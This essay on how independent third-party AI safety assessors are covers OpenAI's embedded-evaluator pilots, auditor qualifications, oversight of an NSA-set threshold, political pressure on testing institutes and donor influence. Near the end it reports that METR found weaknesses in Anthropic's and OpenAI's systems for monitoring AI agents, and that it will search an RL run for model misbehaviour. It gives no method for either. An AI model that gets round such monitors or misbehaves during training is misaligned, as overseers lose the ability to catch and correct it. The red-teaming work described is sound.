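| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI refuses to confirm what employees said |
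| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Approve the staff, decide on further access, request redactions and bar results about internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Every row includes the assessor's right to explain its own limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. It is probably the easiest protection for an assessor to get, because it only disadvantages a company that interferes.

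The most serious restriction is the bar on publishing about internal-only models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but will publish only about released models. Companies often use their strongest models internally first, so the public may learn the least about the most important models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a bad finding, but outsiders wouldn't know whether there had been one.

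Under an unusual rule, Apollo may publish what it hears in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, for instance, Apollo might establish this from the system's logs. The rule has some justification, because casual remarks are often wrong. Apollo may also announce a refusal, which makes stonewalling visible. But OpenAI keeps a list of employees the assessors may speak to, and if anyone else approaches them, they must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An engineer who wants to warn an outsider without telling the company is therefore unlikely to go to Apollo.

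Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not "employee-level". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to appoint them voluntarily, but concluded, it seems rightly, that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. The programme is a pilot, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

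Mowshowitz describes the terms of the other two projects. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable, but officials shouldn't count it as an outside check.

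Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, devices and desks, so money is not the weak point in these arrangements. Staffing is a subtler problem, because OpenAI has to approve the Transluce employees who come in and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair reasons to turn somebody away, but any of them could also be an excuse to exclude a sharp critic. Transluce could deal with this by publishing how many of its people OpenAI rejected. Assessors may also hope to work at OpenAI one day, and the company's protocols include a section on cooling-off periods.

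Delaying publication can do nearly as much damage as vetoing it. OpenAI may ask its assessors to hold back publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September the company's principles for outside assessment already included time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, and security researchers usually give software makers about 90 days to fix one before publishing. It makes much less sense for a conclusion such as "the company's tests miss most deception", which no attacker can use directly. An institute should agree to a fixed number of days for exploitable flaws and no delay for anything else. Findings go out of date quickly even without a formal delay. METR's verdict on the models of July 15 appeared on November 5, 16 weeks later, though the work may have taken most of that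 time.

### Who vets the auditors?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and each has since also agreed to hire external auditors and form an internal team to monitor model safety by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and a board committee should aim to meet by then to review compliance, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet its pledge to hire auditors without a completed audit.

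The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then audits them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosed methods and conflicts, outside review of the auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

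Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from this advice. Readers can easily check her description of the gap against the accord, which is public. Her remedy calls for more caution, because strict accreditation could favour established audit firms over small nonprofits that know the models better. She does accept that neither technical testers nor professional auditors are automatically qualified to judge everything.

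Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR, shows why a definition would help. The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to large corporate customers, and planned to train some 30,000 Accenture staff on it. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year and hardly depends on Anthropic, so it may satisfy Anthropic's rule against financial dependence, even though a finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt something Accenture sells.

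Financial auditors have faced a similar threat to their independence. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect auditors.

Who hires and pays auditors may matter even more than the auditors' qualifications. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random selection of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent others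 to recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

Assigning auditors at random would be difficult, because judging a frontier model is harder than measuring smoke and only a handful of teams can do it. A common fund would be easier to copy. The six companies could pay into it, and somebody else could choose each company's auditor. The obvious candidate is a government body such as CAISI, which raises the question of how independent the government's own testers are.

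### Letting someone check the NSA

Richards and Arrington (2026) observe in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that officials have come to view advanced AI systems as strategic national assets rather than ordinary commercial software. Officials who see a model this way have their own reasons to control who tests it and what the testers publish.

The clearest case is the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409, which the NSA helps set and whose director decides which models meet it. In a Federation of American Scientists memo, Mingyan Liu objects that no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. If the benchmark left out an important kind of attack, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and nobody outside the agencies could tell.

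Liu proposes appointing FFRDCs as outside assessors. Her four candidates are Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The arrangement would resemble FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before the government uses them. Liu also asks NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, which would make it harder for officials to favour companies they like.

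She argues that FFRDCs would be independent of AI developers because their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money and have no stake in whether a particular model counts as covered. This is a strong answer to the company side of the six-part test, and a nonprofit like FSI would struggle to match it.

FFRDCs are much less independent of government than of companies, because they depend on their sponsors for money and renewal. The NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre would be checking its own sponsor's benchmark. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, sponsors the other three. Long agreements and the right to refuse compromised work give these centres some protection, but all would find it uncomfortable to report that the NSA's director had got a decision wrong for political reasons.

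The proposal is still worth adopting, because honest mistakes are probably more common than political interference. A second team of experts can find a badly designed test even if the team cannot resist a determined official. To make political interference harder, Congress could require the centre to also send any disagreement with the NSA to the intelligence committees, and could exclude centres that the NSA sponsors.

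The history of JASON shows the value of having a second client. JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government on technical and often secret questions since 1960. In 2002 DARPA stopped sponsoring it after the group refused to accept members the agency had picked, and another Pentagon office took over. When the Pentagon moved to end JASON's contract altogether in 2019, the National Nuclear Security Administration stepped in to keep the group going. JASON's members were able to refuse DARPA's picks in 2002 partly because they had university jobs to go back to. An institute whose staff all depend on one agency's contract can't so easily refuse to hire the people that agency picks.

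### When officials lean on an institute

The American government's testing centre has had little protection from changes in political leadership. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. Since then the centre has had two new names, a new directive and a director who stayed three months. The White House has also planned to move some of its senior officials.

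There is no visible sign that any of this has distorted the centre's measurements, and its results for GLM-5.2 were unwelcome to the administration. Its choice of what to publish may have changed more. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart published detailed tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since the 2025 directive, most of the full evaluations that CAISI has published have been of Chinese models. The reason may be practical, since anyone can download those models and test them without a company's permission. But the pattern also fits the centre's orders to assess adversaries' AI and defend American companies abroad, and an outsider can't tell which explanation matters more.

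A more direct example is Britain's Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which is legally an independent charity. In early July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to its chairman that defence and national security should be at the core of its work. He suggested that its leadership might need to change to reflect this, and noted that the government could review its longer-term funding in 2026. At the time, the institute relied largely on a five-year government grant of £100 million.

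In August, staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute was at risk of collapse. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure in early September, and the institute promised to focus more on defence. Kyle's letter was only one of the causes. More than 90 employees had declared no confidence in the leadership in late 2024. A government is also entitled to ask what it gets for £100 million. But a minister who wants defence research can buy it openly, through a contract that states what the government is paying for. Redirecting a charity that the public believes chooses its own subjects is more damaging, because readers will then wonder about everything else it publishes.

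Officials can also punish a company, and any institute that works with both sides will notice. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars military contractors from using the company's products in their Pentagon work. The designation is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Anthropic sued, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures as probable retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also affected Anthropic.

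Much of that quarrel was about who should decide how the military uses a model, which no test can settle. But Anthropic also argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which is the kind of factual claim that third-party assessors exist to examine. An institute could have measured how often a model misidentified civilian vehicles as military ones, and how reliably it flagged uncertain cases. If the results had supported Anthropic, few institutes that depended on Pentagon contracts would have been willing to publish them while the Pentagon was trying to drive Anthropic out of its supply chain.

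### The dispute over RAND's donors

Institutes that want to avoid this dependence on agencies usually turn to philanthropic money, which has also caused disputes. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have also funded CAIS through Good Ventures. RAND staff had helped with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which included reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful models, and critics believed a donor's worries about catastrophic risk were shaping government policy.

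A RAND spokesman confirmed that its people had taken part and said that RAND exists to share research and expertise with policymakers. That answer is fair but incomplete. Officials had asked for the help. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had also worked on catastrophic risks for years before the grants arrived, and a donor doesn't corrupt people by paying them to keep believing what they already believe.

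The grants were also only about 4% of RAND's revenue, most of which comes from the federal government. But that share is probably a poor measure of independence, because a researcher whose salary comes from one donor depends on that donor however large her organisation is, and $15 million can pay for many AI researchers. An institute should therefore disclose its funding by project as well as in total.

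A donor can influence which topics an institute studies, and this is hard to see in any single report. Open Philanthropy funded research on catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that RAND published a good deal of it. Another donor might have funded work on AI and jobs, or on getting models to soldiers sooner. When several institutes agree on what matters most, it is worth checking whether they share a funder, because that would make their agreement weaker evidence, just as several wargames by one team are weaker evidence than the same number by unrelated teams.

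### Signs that an outsider can check

Published findings that hurt a client or funder are the best evidence of independence, but they take time to accumulate. Suppose an honest assessor would find a serious problem in one model out of five. The chance that three assessments in a row would find none is 0.8³, or about 51%, so three favourable reports from a new institute mean very little. The chance of twenty in a row is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, and readers could then reasonably suspect that the institute was choosing easy subjects or withholding bad results. To make this calculation, they need to know how many assessments the institute has carried out, including unpublished ones.

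Criticising a Chinese model would do little to prove FSI's independence, because none of its clients or funders would mind. A report that one of Meta's models had failed a test built with Scale would be much more convincing, as would a report that a Pentagon programme wasn't ready to use the system it had just bought.

An institute's disclosed funders are the easiest sign of its independence to check. RUSI, a London defence think tank, states on the page for its *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* that Google sponsors the project. The taskforce is to produce guidance on outsiders' access to frontier models, which Google might have to grant. Readers who know this can look out for advice that suits Google. Disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest, so an institute should say whether the sponsor saw a draft or suggested changes. It can also disclose the terms on which it works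 with a company. Transluce plans to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, and FSI could do the same.

Refused projects are harder for outsiders to see because institutes usually don't disclose them. JASON's refusal of DARPA's candidates became known only because the group lost its sponsor over it. An institute could publish each year how many commissions it had declined and why, without naming anyone. For example, it might report that it declined two because the client wanted to approve the conclusions and one because a fellow had a stake in the product. Reporting no refusals for several years would suggest that the institute had been either very lucky or too willing to accept clients' terms.

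When a company keeps working with an assessor that has publicly criticized it, this suggests that the assessor is willing to criticize and the company is willing to accept it. On March 26, 2026, METR reported that it had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents after spending three weeks trying to get around them. Less than seven months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. On October 22, METR published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, which it had found with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Within four weeks, OpenAI announced METR as an embedded assessor. The second case is weaker evidence, because METR and OpenAI may have been close to an agreement before the report came out.

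Both companies could also use METR's findings, because a company that knows about the holes in its monitoring system can fix them before anyone is harmed. A harder test of independence would be a finding that lost a company a month's sales or ended a programme that an agency had defended before Congress. If that company or agency hired the same institute again the following year, on terms no worse than before, that would be strong evidence that the institute could report honestly without losing work.
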